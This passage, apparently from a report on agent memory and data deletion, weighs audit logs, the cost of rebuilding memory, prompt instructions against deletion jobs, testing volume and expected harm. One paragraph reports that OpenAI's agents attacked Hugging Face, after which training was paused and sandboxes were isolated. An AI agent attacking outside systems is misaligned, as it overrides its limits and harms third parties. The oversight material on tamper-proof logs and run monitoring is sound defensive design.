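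Losing the history also makes it harder to repair an agent's memory. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's learning is a net gain only if the system can find and undo the update that later made the agent worse. If an agent learned a wrong refund rule from a complaint that no longer exists, staff may see that the rule is wrong but not where it came from or what else it affected.

A separate protected log could preserve much of this evidence. The sandbox's host would write it, and the agent could neither read nor change it. The log would list each record's random identifier, when the service created and deleted the record, which records it came from and which runs read it, but not its text. Random identifiers are safer than codes computed from the text, because someone could recover a phone number by computing the code for every possible number and finding the match.

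Such a log can show that run 412 read a certain record before issuing a refund, but not what the record contained. If investigators need the text, the operator can keep an encrypted copy that only they can open, then destroy the key on a set date. Any law requiring erasure still applies to that copy, so it needs its own justification and deadline. The log and the copy both take storage and staff time, and the copy would be an attractive target for thieves.

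### Adding controls late

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause had several purposes, so not all of the lost time can be attributed to isolating the sandboxes. But a company that adds controls late may lose weeks of work on top of the engineering. The engineering may also take more than one attempt, as OpenAI's repair of its package server did.

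An operator that already has a support agent also has to deal with old records. If the memory service never recorded which complaints each summary came from, a deletion job can't find the summaries linked to a deleted complaint. Staff could reconstruct the links by hand or with a model, with some errors. They could also delete every summary and build new ones from the original messages that are still within their deadlines.

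Rebuilding can be expensive. In *MemoryTax*, building Mem0's memory for a 19-session conversation cost $0.45 with GPT-6 Luna and $25.88 with Claude Opus 5.5. For 10,000 customers with histories of that length, the cost would be $4,500 or $258,800. An operator that had recorded the links from the start would rebuild only the summaries affected by a deletion. One that switched to a plain search of the original messages could skip rebuilding.

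### The cost of relying on an instruction

The prompt version of the 30-day rule is 56 words, or roughly 75 tokens. If each run takes 35 steps and the application sends the prompt at every step, 1,000 runs a day use about 2.6 million extra tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs less than $3 a day.

Carrying out the instruction takes more work than storing it in the prompt, because the agent has to search its memories, files and ticket notes at the start of every run. If each search takes 20 seconds, 1,000 runs a day use about 5.6 hours of machine time, while a deletion job would do its part of the work once a night. The search also brings old complaints back into the context window shortly before the agent deletes them.

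Testing is a larger expense, because an operator needs many runs to detect rare failures. If an agent makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, the operator can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The operator has to repeat the tests whenever the model or prompt changes. Comparing two versions of an instruction also takes many runs. *VibeMemBench* used 444 runs for each condition, and its uncertainty ranges were still 8 to 12 percentage points wide.

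Between tests, the operator needs to monitor the agent's runs. A person would need an hour to check 20 runs a day for leftover case details, at 3 minutes each. A model could check more, but any excerpts it saved as evidence would be new copies of the customers' details and would need a deletion deadline too.

The remaining cost is the expected harm from records that the agent misses:

expected daily harm = records due × share missed × chance that a missed record causes harm × cost of that harm

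Suppose 1,000 records are due for deletion each day, the agent misses 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 100 of the missed records later causes $5,000 of harm. The expected harm is $50 a day, or $1,500 a month. This estimate depends heavily on the share missed, which takes thousands of tests to measure. The same formula applies to a deletion timer, which would miss as many records as the agent if its labels were wrong for 1 record in 1,000.
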